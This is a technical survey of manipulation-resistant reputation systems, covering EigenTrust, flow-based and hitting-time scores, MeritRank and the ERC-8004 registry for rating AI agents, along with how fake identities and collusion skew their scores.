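*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes EigenTrust as the idea behind Google's PageRank applied to peer-to-peer networks. PageRank's imaginary surfer follows links between web pages and sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. EigenTrust replaces the links with shares of trust earned through downloads, and its jumps lead only to pre-trusted peers. Someone who adds a thousand fake pages to the web will therefore receive some of PageRank's random jumps, but would receive none of EigenTrust's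 by adding a thousand fake peers.

The restart also makes trust decay with distance. *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, 2007) expresses PageRank as a sum over paths in which longer paths count for less. In EigenTrust's notation, each extra step multiplies a path's contribution by 1 − a. A four-step path keeps about 41% of its weight if a is 0.2 and about 6% if a is 0.5.

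### A worked example with a ring of two

Suppose a network has four peers. P is pre-trusted and gives all its trust to H, an honest peer. H gives 90% of its trust back to P and 10% to M1, which once sent H a good file. M1 and M2 belong to the same attacker and rate only each other.

Let a be 0.2. All the trust starts with P. After one round, P has 0.20 and H has 0.80. After two rounds, P has 0.78, H has 0.16 and M1 has 0.06. The scores swing back and forth, then settle at about 0.47 for P, 0.38 for H, 0.08 for M1 and 0.07 for M2.

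M1 and M2 together hold 0.15, although H sends them only 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.03 in each round. They lose 20% of their trust to the restart each round and pass the rest back and forth. Their total stops growing when this loss equals the inflow, at 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. In general, a closed ring holds 1/a times the trust that flows into it from outside.

| a | P | H | M1 and M2 together | Ring's total compared with its inflow |
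|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 2 times |

As a approaches zero, the ring receives nearly all the trust. Raising a reduces the ring's share but also keeps trust close to P, so honest peers several steps from P get very low scores.

Adding a thousand more fake peers to the ring would not increase its total score, which depends only on a and the inflow. But one invented partner more than doubles M1's score. If M1 rated nobody, its trust would go back to P and its score would be only 0.03. M2 gets 0.07 without any rating from an honest peer. We should expect some trick like this, because DeFigueiredo and colleagues proved that global scores are open to manipulation.

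The protection depends entirely on choosing honest pre-trusted peers. If M1 were pre-trusted along with P, the ring's total would rise from 0.15 to 0.58. Kamvar and colleagues write that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group, so they suggest having very few. They leave how to choose these peers to later research.

### The simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated network with 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers attached themselves to the best-connected peers and answered many of the popular searches. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

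Downloaders chose randomly among the peers offering a file, with each peer's chance proportional to its score. They reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a record. The random choice was needed because always choosing the peer with the highest score spread the work unevenly. In a test of that approach with 20 good peers, one peer ended up supplying nearly every file it could, and its lead was largely luck, since a different peer led in each run.

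In threat model A, malicious peers supply only bad files and give good ratings to other malicious peers they happen to meet. In model B, they know one another from the start and form a ring, as M1 and M2 do. When 40% of the peers belonged to such a ring and users chose sources at random, about 87% of downloads were bad. With EigenTrust, about 10% were bad, and honest mistakes probably account for around half of those. Without pre-trusted peers, forming a ring greatly increased the attackers' scores.

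In Model C, the ring's members also supply some good files as camouflage. In a network of 53 good peers (including the pre-trusted ones) and 20 malicious ones, the attackers did the most harm when half their files were good. At that level, 28% of all downloads were bad. Kamvar and colleagues stress the burden on the attackers, who had to supply many good files. If more than half of an attacker's files are bad, its local scores eventually turn negative and it loses the trust it had gained.

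A peer can avoid this problem by cheating rarely. If it sends one virus in every hundred files, its local score after 100 downloads is still 98, and the paper acknowledges that EigenTrust does not address this attack. That seemed tolerable in 2003 because people mostly shared music and video, not programs. It would be less tolerable if an agent that handled customers' money stole from one in every hundred of them.

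A Sybil attacker can also exploit the 10% chance given to newcomers by filling the pool of unknown peers with fakes and replacing each one after it supplies one bad file. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that downloaders almost never pick them. Kamvar and colleagues propose making new peers complete a task to join, such as reading distorted text in an image, but AI agents can now do that easily.

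All these results assume that the scores are calculated correctly. In a network without a central server, a peer cannot be left to report its own score, so several other peers calculate it and the majority decides. A mathematical function assigns these calculators, so peers cannot choose them. Kamvar and colleagues admit that a group controlling more than 40% of the network could still influence the vote. Their simulations with up to 70% malicious peers test the scoring formula but leave out this influence on the vote.

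### Spies who do good work and vouch for bad peers

In Model D, some attackers act as spies. They supply only good files, so honest peers trust them, and they give all their own trust to partner attackers that supply only bad files. M1 and M2 could work this way, with M1 doing honest work for H and M2 cheating everyone who relies on its score of 0.07. The spies launder reputation between roles by using a good record as suppliers to gain influence as raters.

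For this test, Kamvar and colleagues used 63 good peers and 40 malicious ones, and tried ten ways of dividing the malicious peers between spies and partners. The attackers caused around 5,000 bad downloads by supplying about 500 good files, twice as many bad downloads as they caused with the same number of good files in model C. The researchers highlight one split in which the attackers supplied only about 100 good files and did almost as much damage as in the others. They identify it as the first split on their list, but that one has no spies, so they probably meant the second, which has one.

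EigenTrust still did better than random choice in every split. But the paper concludes that attackers would probably prefer this strategy, because spies never supply bad files and so keep their standing. The paper's widely quoted claim that EigenTrust works with up to 70% malicious peers comes from models A and B.

Donato and colleagues repeated the attacks with 100 good peers and 5 pre-trusted ones and reported the share of downloads that were bad. The last column shows the results for model D after they added their own checks.

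| Malicious share of the network | A: acting alone | B: ring | C: camouflage | D: spies | D with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 23% | 3% |
| 25% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10% | 22% | 56% | 2% |
| 70% | 14% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% | 2% |

When a quarter of the network was malicious, spies made bad downloads more than five times as common as a simple ring did. EigenTrust fails here because it assumes that peers who supply honest files also give honest ratings, and spies deliberately exploit that assumption.

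Donato and colleagues' remedy uses the bad ratings that normalisation discards. They first calculate each peer's "badness" from the complaints against it, giving more weight to complaints from trusted peers. They then calculate its "dishonesty" by adding up the badness of the peers it has rated. A spy has no badness, since nobody complains about its files, but it has high dishonesty because the partners it supports have high badness.

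If these checks distrusted every peer with above-average badness or dishonesty, they would penalise many good peers when attackers were few. Careful tuning kept such errors below 3%, but a real network would have to be tuned without knowing which peers were malicious. Once complaints affect trust, malicious peers can also file false ones, and Donato and colleagues left open how to stop a group from smearing honest peers this way.

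Another check follows the ratings backwards, starting from the pre-trusted peers and moving from each peer to the peers that gave it trust. In model D the attackers never give good peers any trust, so the check never reaches an attacker. Attackers can get around this by giving trust to a few good peers, but they then lose some of the trust they would otherwise keep.

Fan and colleagues questioned the assumption that good suppliers rate honestly by simulating good suppliers who sometimes rated others dishonestly, perhaps out of jealousy. When 40% of these suppliers' ratings were dishonest and 10–30% of the peers were malicious, EigenTrust produced more bad downloads than choosing suppliers at random. EigenTrust++ therefore keeps separate scores for a peer's service and its ratings, and passes trust mainly between peers that behave and rate alike.

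*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) notes that mainstream trust models have seldom included penalties for unreliable endorsements, although earlier researchers had seen the need for them.

### Real collusion in the Maze network

*An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) uses records of real attackers rather than simulated ones, which follow a script. Researchers at Peking University ran Maze, a file-sharing network whose central server logged every transfer. In about a month in early 2005, more than 161,000 users made over 32 million transfers.

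Maze rewarded uploads with points that users could exchange for faster downloads. An upload earned more points than the same download used up, so two users could both gain points by repeatedly sending each other the same files. One user uploaded a single DVD image 29 times. Others opened extra accounts and used those accounts' free starting points to download from their main account.

The researchers identified fourteen likely colluders, though they could not prove intent. They calculated the scores EigenTrust would have given Maze's users, with ten pre-trusted users and the parameter a set to 0.1. They measured trust by how much one user had downloaded from another, because the logs did not record whether the files were good. The colluders were trying to cheat the points system, not EigenTrust, so a deliberate attack on EigenTrust might have been more successful.

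Even so, many of them scored as well as honest users who had uploaded similar amounts. One colluder, called Larry in the paper, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, nearly all of it to fellow colluders. But Ted, a pre-trusted user, had downloaded 734 kilobytes from him, a fraction of a typical song. That raised Larry's score about eightfold and moved him from 1,905th place to 334th.

Such a small upload was enough because Ted was pre-trusted and had downloaded little. He had uploaded more than anyone else but had downloaded only 124 megabytes, so Larry's 734 kilobytes gave him 0.59% of Ted's trust. The restart alone gave Ted a score of at least 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. Larry therefore received at least 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.0059, or about 0.00005, which is nearly all of his gain. Ted did nothing wrong; he only downloaded a file. An attacker would not have to know which users were pre-trusted, since uploading to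 many prominent users would probably reach one of them.

EigenTrust also gave low scores to users who deserved better. Wayne, who showed no sign of colluding, had supplied files to 722 accounts, mostly at his own university. The university's 4,224 users exchanged 15 terabytes among themselves but sent only 172 gigabytes to the rest of Maze, so they received little trust from outside. In a related paper, *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat*, Lian, Peng and colleagues (2006) estimated that about 5% of users belonged to such clusters. Two of these users had each uploaded more than 300 gigabytes but had the same rank as an outsider who had uploaded less than 10.

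A low score for Wayne may have been reasonable for strangers elsewhere, but his fellow students had good reason to trust him. Lian and colleagues proposed that users rely first on their own experience, then on the experience of people they had downloaded from, and on EigenTrust only if neither helped. In a simulation based on Maze's logs, users' own experience covered only about 3% of traffic. Adding their contacts' experience raised this to about 60%, leaving the other 40% to EigenTrust.

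### Cryptocurrency rankings and AI judges

The company Karma3 Labs now offers rankings based on EigenTrust scores through a service called OpenRank. According to The Defiant's *Karma3 Labs Raises a $4.5M Seed Round* (2024), OpenRank's early uses included community ratings of add-ons for MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, and recommendations on the social networks Lens and Farcaster. EigenCloud, an OpenRank partner, reports that more than 500 airdrops (giveaways of cryptocurrency tokens) have used OpenRank to reward reputable users. A good score can therefore be worth money, which gives people a reason to seek the kind of attention from trusted accounts that Larry got from Ted.

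EigenCloud lets others repeat the calculation, so an operator who publishes a wrong result can lose money. This is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote among peers, but it checks only the arithmetic, so dishonest ratings still produce a misleading score.

Several researchers have adapted this kind of ranking to AI agents. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes ranking agents by both how often other agents call them and how well they perform. In a simulation, five to ten fake agents called one another to appear popular, but gained much less from this than they did in a ranking based on calls alone. However, these agents were also slower and riskier than average, so they could be identified by their performance, and malicious agents that did good work would be harder to detect.

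Agents also change in ways that file-sharing peers did not. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities and does not handle an owner replacing an agent's code or an agent behaving differently across topics. Some newer designs calculate a separate score for each topic.

AI models can also supply the ratings. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), language models judged which of two other models' answers better fitted a written set of values, such as kindness. The judges did not know which models had written the answers. EigenTrust then combined the verdicts, giving more weight to judges that had themselves scored well. The scores settled without pre-trusted models or a restart because every judge gave every model at least a little trust, so no group was completely closed.

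This again assumes that good performers are good judges, and Chang and colleagues doubt that it holds for every trait. They think that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but that plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech. They tested the method on graduate-level science questions, which have right answers, by having 15 models judge one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking ordered 93 of the 105 pairs of models correctly. Science questions suit the assumption well, though, because a model that knows the chemistry can both answer a question and recognise a correct answer.

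None of these models had been set up to cheat, but a company that entered a dozen versions of its model, all trained to prefer a style they shared, might raise their scores even though the judges never saw any names.

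## Which trust scores can resist fake identities: proofs and designs

In the four-peer example, M1 more than doubled its EigenTrust score by inventing one partner, even though the pre-trusted peer was honest. Some other formulas limit such gains more tightly, and researchers have proved those limits. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares the field to cryptography before it had a theory. Many operators protect their scores by keeping the formula secret or by not using the scores for anything important, but an open registry for agents that handle money can't do either.

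### Why a score needs a starting point

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A reputation function is any rule that turns a trust graph into scores. It is symmetric if renaming the participants leaves each position in the graph with the same score. Basic PageRank is symmetric because its scores depend only on who links to whom.

Loiseau (2016) distinguishes two kinds of Sybil-proofness in the lecture slides *Network Economics*. Under a value-Sybil-proof function, creating fakes never gives an attacker or any of its fakes a higher score than the attacker had before. Under a rank-Sybil-proof function, creating fakes never lets any of them catch up with anyone who scored higher than the attacker before. The theorem is about rank and excludes useless rules such as giving everyone the same score.

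The proof relies on copying the graph. Suppose M ranks 60th among 100 participants and Tess ranks first. M creates 100 new identities and connects them to each other with the same pattern of arrows as the original 100. The graph now has two identical halves, and swapping their names changes nothing, so a symmetric function must give Tess and her fake copy the same score. M controls the copy, so M shares first place without having done any work for anyone. If the graph is on a public ledger, M can download it. Loiseau adds that the theorem holds even if an attacker may create only one extra identity.

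*The Trust Fabric* (2025), a proposal for networks of AI agents, uses a variant of PageRank and presents it as more robust to Sybil attacks. The formula gives each agent some base trust, which can be uniform or set to suit the application. If it is uniform, the score is symmetric, so M's trick works.

A trust root breaks the symmetry between the real half of the graph and M's copy. M can copy the root's position but not the root itself, and no arrow leads from the real root into the copied half, so everyone there scores zero. This works only if buyers know the root by some means other than the graph, the root is honest, and all trust flows from it. A personalised score easily meets the first two conditions because the buyer is its own root, but a buyer with no history has no arrows to follow. Stokkink tried to formalise reputation that starts from nothing, found that a strictly attack-proof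 system could never start, and suggested initially crediting some well-known identities with work.

A root alone does not make a trust score Sybil-proof, as M1's gain under EigenTrust shows. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cautiously summarizes Cheng and Friedman's positive result as showing that some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

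One of the best-studied asymmetric scores treats each arrow as a pipe with limited capacity. The maximum flow from A to a stranger is the most trust that can pass through the pipes at once. A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from A to the stranger. The maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut.

Suppose A trusts B and C, who are both honest but have both been taken in by M:

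| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 |
| A | C | 8 |
| B | E, an honest provider | 6 |
| C | E | 5 |
| B | M | 3 |
| C | M | 2 |
| M | each of M's 1,000 fakes | 1,000,000 |

E's score is 6 + 5 = 11. M's score is 3 + 2 = 5, the combined capacity of the two attack edges. M can add fake identities, draw arrows of any size among them and send trust in circles between them, but no more than 5 units of trust can reach M. To score higher, M has to win more trust from honest participants. If A lowered its trust in C to 1, M's score would fall to 3 + 1 = 4, because the smallest cut would then include the arrow from A to C.

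M may still be able to overtake a rival by withdrawing its trust. Suppose A trusts M at 5 and the rival at 4, and M passes up to 4 more to the rival, who scores 8. If M withdraws its trust, the rival drops to 4 and M moves ahead, though its own score is still 5. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say it is both, which is wrong if attackers may redirect their own trust. Loiseau gives PathRank, which ranks participants by their shortest path from the root, as an example of a function that is both. Anyone whose shortest path runs through M already ranks below M, so M has no reason to cut that path.

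The parallel attack is a weakness that matters more in practice. If A calculates each score separately, M and all 1,000 fakes can score 5 each. If a buyer hires anyone scoring above 4, it might then hire all of them in turn. The cut limits their combined score only if they must share the same flow. *AgentValve* (2026), which uses flow to limit payments, lists Ostra (for unwanted messages) and SumUp (for votes) as earlier systems that share out capacity this way.

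Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in 1999, was an early working example of a trust score that limited fake accounts. Members certified one another as apprentice, journeyer or master, and the site calculated a flow for each level from a few trusted members, the roots. Members closer to the roots had more capacity, and each accepted account used up one unit. A member with a capacity of 4 therefore used one unit and could pass on three. If that member mistakenly certified an attacker, at most three of the attacker's accounts could get in as a result, however many the attacker created. An attacker who fooled a member next to a root could get in far more. The calculation also determined only who belonged to the community, so a skilled developer with bad intentions could be accepted.

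### Maximum flow on real agent payments

Ramji and colleagues apply the method to payments between agents. In Anduin, trust runs from a buyer to the providers it already pays, then to other buyers who pay those providers, and finally to new providers those buyers use. Each arrow's capacity is the money paid over the past 90 days.

Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. A second buyer has paid that provider and a new one $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. The new provider scores $4, because all the flow has to pass through the first buyer's $4. This cap left many providers tied for 78% of the buyers tested. A variant called amplified flow multiplies the first buyer's $4 by the number of other buyers who connect that buyer to the new provider, here two, which raises the score to $8. In both versions, an attacker with no honest customers cannot score more than it has paid to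 the first buyer's known providers, however many wallets it opens.

The test used 813 buyers who later tried a provider that was new to them. Each buyer had about 381 candidates on average. The table shows how often each score ranked the chosen provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first or in the top ten for all 813 buyers.

| Score based on | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
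|---|---|---|---|
| Total use by anyone | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by buyers with a provider in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Amplified flow predicts almost as well as counting buyers and costs 23 times as much to cheat. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. But an attacker targeting only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, can reach the top of that buyer's list for $291.

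The real costs to an attacker may be even lower. The attacker has to pay honest providers, but it may be able to use or resell the services it gets in return. A provider could also agree to refund the money, as sellers did on Taobao. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers and has never done real work for an honest buyer, so it doesn't cover an attacker who first earns trust through real work, as Jia Tan did. The accuracy figures are based on which provider a buyer tried next, even if the buyer later regretted the choice.

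### When participants spend their reputation

In file-sharing networks and similar systems, participants earn a high score by working for others and use it to get work done for themselves. This makes fakes more valuable, because a fake with a modest score can consume work until the score runs out, and its owner can then create another.

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, call an attack strongly beneficial if the work gained can grow without limit compared with the work invested. They argued that such an attack exists against every scoring rule that meets four conditions:

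1. Participants with no dealings do not affect anyone else's score.
2. Apart from the observer, names don't matter.
3. A single good report can raise a stranger's score.
4. Nobody can gain by misreporting their dealings.

In their proof, Jo has worked for Ian, so Ian gives weight to Jo's reports. If a stranger, Kim, works for Jo and Jo reports it, Ian will do some work for Kim. But Ian cannot tell Kim from a fake that Jo has made up, so Jo can file the same report about the fake and Ian will work for it too. The argument also applies to personalised scores, because the second condition already lets Ian treat himself differently from everyone else.

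Stannat and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, found that the proof ignores the work Jo first had to do for Ian. Once that work is counted, a single fake makes the attack only weakly beneficial, meaning that the work gained per unit of work done stays bounded. Seuken and Parkes agreed. The Delft group restored the impossibility result with a stronger third condition, which requires that adding more fakes beside the first must not lower the first one's score. Jo's initial work then stays fixed while the number of fakes, and the work they receive, can grow without limit.

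Seuken and Parkes had meanwhile reached a similar result by another route in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), which counts Jo's earlier work as part of the work an attack requires. Strongly beneficial attacks are unavoidable if the rule must let Jo pass Ian's trust to any number of strangers, but can be prevented if it only has to let Jo pass it to one. The paper's solution gives Jo's recommendations a budget that shrinks whenever Ian works for somebody Jo recommended. Once the budget is gone, Ian ignores Jo's recommendations until Jo does more work. Weakly beneficial attacks remain possible under any rule that lets Jo pass Ian's trust to even one stranger and gives nobody a reason to misreport.

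Stannat and colleagues' conditions for resistance include a similar limit. All the fakes that Jo vouches for directly must together score no more than one of them would alone. If Jo is honest and has found fifty good providers, they must also split the credit, and the researchers acknowledge that some honest participants get less than they deserve. They also call their standard of resistance rather loose, since it requires only that an attack's return be finite. A system could meet it even if an attack yielded a thousand hours of work for each hour invested.

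Credit networks avoid the problem by making participants liable for the debts of anyone they vouch for. If Jo vouches for a fake identity that doesn't repay Ian, Jo owes Ian the debt, so Jo gains nothing by inventing it. Seuken and Parkes point out that this depends on people already trusting one another enough to extend credit.

### PageRank and hitting time under attack

M1 and M2 gained under EigenTrust because the imaginary inspector went back and forth between them and each visit counted. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) counts only the first visit. A participant's personalised hitting-time score is the chance that the inspector, starting from the observer, reaches that participant before the walk ends.

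In the four-peer network, with a 0.2 chance of ending at each step, M1's score as seen from P is 0.15 with or without M2, because nothing that happens after the inspector reaches M1 affects that score. Liu and colleagues prove that once attackers have withdrawn their trust in everyone else, fakes cannot help them further. Withdrawing trust doesn't raise the attackers' own score, and in a well-connected network it barely lowers anyone else's. But if every provider withdrew its trust, there would be no chains left to follow.

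They compared personalised hitting time with global PageRank, personalised PageRank and a global version of hitting time whose walks start anywhere. The simulations had 500 participants, each of whom had dealt with 50 others. Fakes helped attackers most under the global scores, because some walks started at the fakes. Under personalised PageRank, a single fake moved an attacker up by about 70 places on average, while attackers hardly moved under personalised hitting time.

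A score also has to help honest users choose. In a second test, each honest participant picked the highest-scoring candidate from a random 5% of the network, and the researchers counted the successful deals. Each attacker had ten fake identities. Personalised hitting time gave the best results once attackers made up more than 4% of participants in a sparse network, or 10% in a dense one. With fewer attackers, the global scores did slightly better in the sparse network, and a plain average of everyone's ratings did best in the dense one.

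These networks were artificial, and the simulation made trustworthy participants better at finding other trustworthy ones, so it included nobody like EigenTrust's spies, who do good work but vouch for cheats. The proof also covers only M1's score. M2, which no honest peer has rated, gets 0.12 in the four-peer network, so M1's owner has a second identity with a score almost as high.

### Looking for fakes in a social network

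Some defences try to separate fake users from real ones by the structure of a social network. SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest users are well connected to one another and that only a few links, called attack edges, connect them to the fakes. If so, short random walks from known honest users will seldom reach the fakes.

Suppose 10,000 honest users have 20 honest friends each, and ten of them have also befriended a fake. A ten-step random walk from an honest user has roughly a 0.05% chance of reaching a fake. If 1,000 fakes each befriend 20 honest users, the chance rises to about 61%, and the walks no longer separate honest users from fakes.

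Evidence from Renren, then a large Chinese social network, suggests that the second case is realistic. In 2011 Zhi Yang and colleagues studied more than 660,000 fake accounts there. The fakes had befriended ordinary users instead of forming tight groups, and most of the links between fakes seemed to be accidental. People accept friend requests from strangers more readily than the theory assumed.

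Attackers can also defeat methods that look for such a bottleneck by connecting at the edge of the network, according to a proof by Schoenebeck and colleagues cited in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. These methods can also mistake honest users for fakes. They would have flagged Wayne's university in the Maze network, because its users dealt mostly with one another.

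The links available to analyse between agents are payments and ratings, not friendships. Half of the payments in Ramji and colleagues' data were for a cent or less, so if a method counted every payment as a link, an attacker could buy attack edges for about a cent each.

### MeritRank and the limits of decay

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that fakes will get in and use decay to limit what they gain. They add three kinds of decay to existing personalised scores:

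- Transitivity decay ends a walk with probability α at each step, much as EigenTrust's restart does.
- Connectivity decay cuts a participant's score by a fraction β if too many of the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary.
- Epoch decay reduces old trust by a fraction γ in each new period.

Connectivity decay is the most original of the three. An attacker's fake identities often connect to the rest of the network through a single attack edge, so every walk to them passes through one point. Well-established participants usually have several independent connections.

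The researchers tested the design on three years of posts, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members jointly run a cryptocurrency system. The graph had 2,057 users and 35,853 arrows. They picked the attacker from the ten most reputable users and repeated the attack every week. Transitivity decay stopped the attacker's gain from growing without limit as the attacker added fake identities, and connectivity decay reduced the gain further. Scores based on random walks resisted the attack better than scores based on maximum flow, which are open to parallel attacks.

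Epoch decay made things worse. As old trust faded, new ratings counted for more, and the attacker could create new fake identities every week. Honest users whose best work was months old lost standing to them. Discounting old evidence gives an advantage to whoever can produce new evidence most easily, but many rating systems do it because it seems sensible.

The other two kinds of decay lower the scores of honest newcomers. With transitivity decay (α) at 0.4, only 22% of walks survive three steps, so a good provider far from the buyer gets little trust. With connectivity decay (β) at 0.5, a newcomer rated by only one established participant loses half its score, as does a fake behind one attack edge. Either can escape the penalty by impressing a second participant. Nasrulin and colleagues found that connectivity decay changed scores less overall than transitivity decay did, but they didn't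 measure whether the changes led anyone to make worse choices.

The MeritRank paper also conjectures that a decentralised reputation system cannot simultaneously cover every kind of contribution, do without specially trusted parties and fully resist Sybil attacks. A trusted authority can check identities, but then everyone depends on it. Cryptographic proofs can verify that a computer stored a file, but not that somebody wrote a useful report. Ratings from other participants can cover any contribution, but fake identities can also submit ratings. The argument considers only these three designs and does not rule out a fourth that meets all three goals, though it agrees with Douceur's case for a central authority. MeritRank relies on trusted parties more than the conjecture suggests. In the experiments, walks began from the ten users with the highest scores, so an attacker who reached the top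 ten became a trust root.

Decay limits how far trust can travel, but it can't detect a lie. An honest provider and a cheat at the same distance, with the same connections, lose the same amount. It can even fail to limit fakes if the rest of the formula rewards them. *NostrAgent* (2026), an identity system for AI agents, halves trust at every step from a buyer's chosen roots and ignores chains of more than four steps. It then combines the chains as if each were independent evidence:

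trust = 1 − (1 − chain 1) × (1 − chain 2) × …

Suppose a root fully vouches for M, M vouches for ten fakes, and each fake vouches for a cheat. Each three-step chain is worth 0.5³ = 0.125, but together they give the cheat a score of 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 0.74. With fifty fakes, the score is above 0.99. An honest provider with a single two-step chain gets at most 0.25. The *NostrAgent* paper says the design deters Sybil attacks by imposing a cost per identity but does not formally resist them. Its protection therefore depends on how the cost of creating the fakes compares with what the cheat can steal.

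### TrustChain: records that both parties sign

All these calculations start from reports of who dealt with whom. Stannat and colleagues assume the reports are honest and mention TrustChain, a record system also developed at Delft, as one way to secure them. In TrustChain, each participant keeps its own chain of past dealings, and both parties sign every entry. The TrustChain drafts propose using such records for AI agents, together with trust scores of the kinds described here.

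The second signature stops a provider from recording a fake job with an honest buyer, who would have to sign the entry. The links between entries also make it hard to delete an unfavorable one unnoticed. But one owner holds the keys to both M1 and M2, so they can sign any number of entries with each other. Those entries would be valid, and only the scoring formula could keep them from counting.

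## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs small programs called smart contracts. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without any earlier relationship. According to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*, De Rossi is head of AI at MetaMask and Crapis is AI lead at the Ethereum Foundation. A rating in ERC-8004 needs only the reviewer's signature, whereas an entry in TrustChain needs signatures from both parties. The ERC-8004 contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and within a week on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

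### Three registries and one enforced rule

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token and a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, what it claims to do and where to reach its services. An owner can sell the token or give it away. Ratings refer to the agent's number, so whoever buys the token also gets the agent's past ratings, much like people who bought old Taobao accounts from brokers. Not every transfer is a sale. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

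The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record holds:

- the number of the agent and the address of the reviewer's wallet;
- a value, which may be negative and may have decimal places;
- up to two tags that say what the value measures, such as "quality" or "uptime";
- a mark if the reviewer has withdrawn the rating.

A record can also point to a file with more detail, including the task and a proof of payment. Withdrawn ratings stay visible, and anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the agent gave a refund. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a search site for the registry, explains that the contract takes the reviewer's address from the transaction. This means nobody can submit a rating from someone else's wallet without stealing its key.

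The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. By mid-May 2026, nobody had confirmed a working version on any of the three main networks, so buyers could rely only on identities and ratings.

The contract bars only an agent's owner, and any operator the owner has authorised, from rating that agent. It identifies them by address, so an owner can open a new wallet, send it a few cents for fees and rate the agent from there.

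In the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to give feedback on it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this step, but according to that draft it only partly reduced spam because Sybil attacks were still possible. An agent's owner could authorise fake clients. The contract that went live has no such step, so an agent can no longer silence an unhappy client by withholding permission, but someone can now give a competitor a bad rating without ever having hired it.

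### Why the designers left scoring to others

De Rossi and colleagues wanted the contract to make ratings public in a common format, so that many services could compete to interpret them. They did not intend a raw average of all ratings to serve as a trust score. Anyone can recalculate a score from Ethereum's records or switch to another scorer, whereas Amazon and Taobao control their own records and can delete what they like. The designers also wanted the strength of the checks to match the value at risk, which can range from a pizza order to a medical diagnosis, so no single formula would suit both.

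The contract calculates a simple average, but the person or program requesting it must name the reviewers to include. Suppose agent A is considering an agent to handle its invoices and names only reviewers it trusts. This creates a two-step chain of trust from A to the reviewers and from them to the invoice agent, and fake reviewers outside A's list have no effect. However, the registry does not help A choose the reviewers. The designers expected others to build reputation systems for reviewers, but none had emerged as of the study described below.

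Quicknode gives each rated agent a score from 0 to 100, based on feedback, validation, resistance to Sybil attacks and reliability. It excludes feedback with values outside that range or tags that are not on an approved list, and it penalises feedback from wallets with little history. The company publishes the formula so that anyone can check a score, but attackers can also use it to prepare wallets with enough history in advance. The reliability component falls when reviewers withdraw many of their ratings, so a competitor could apparently harm an agent by repeatedly rating it and then withdrawing the ratings.

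### Ratings on three blockchains

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, the fees and many of the payments to agents. They set four conditions for a usable score:

1. The ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings cannot move the score wherever an attacker wants.
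3. Each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than an attacker could gain from it.

They concluded that the registry met none of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
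| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
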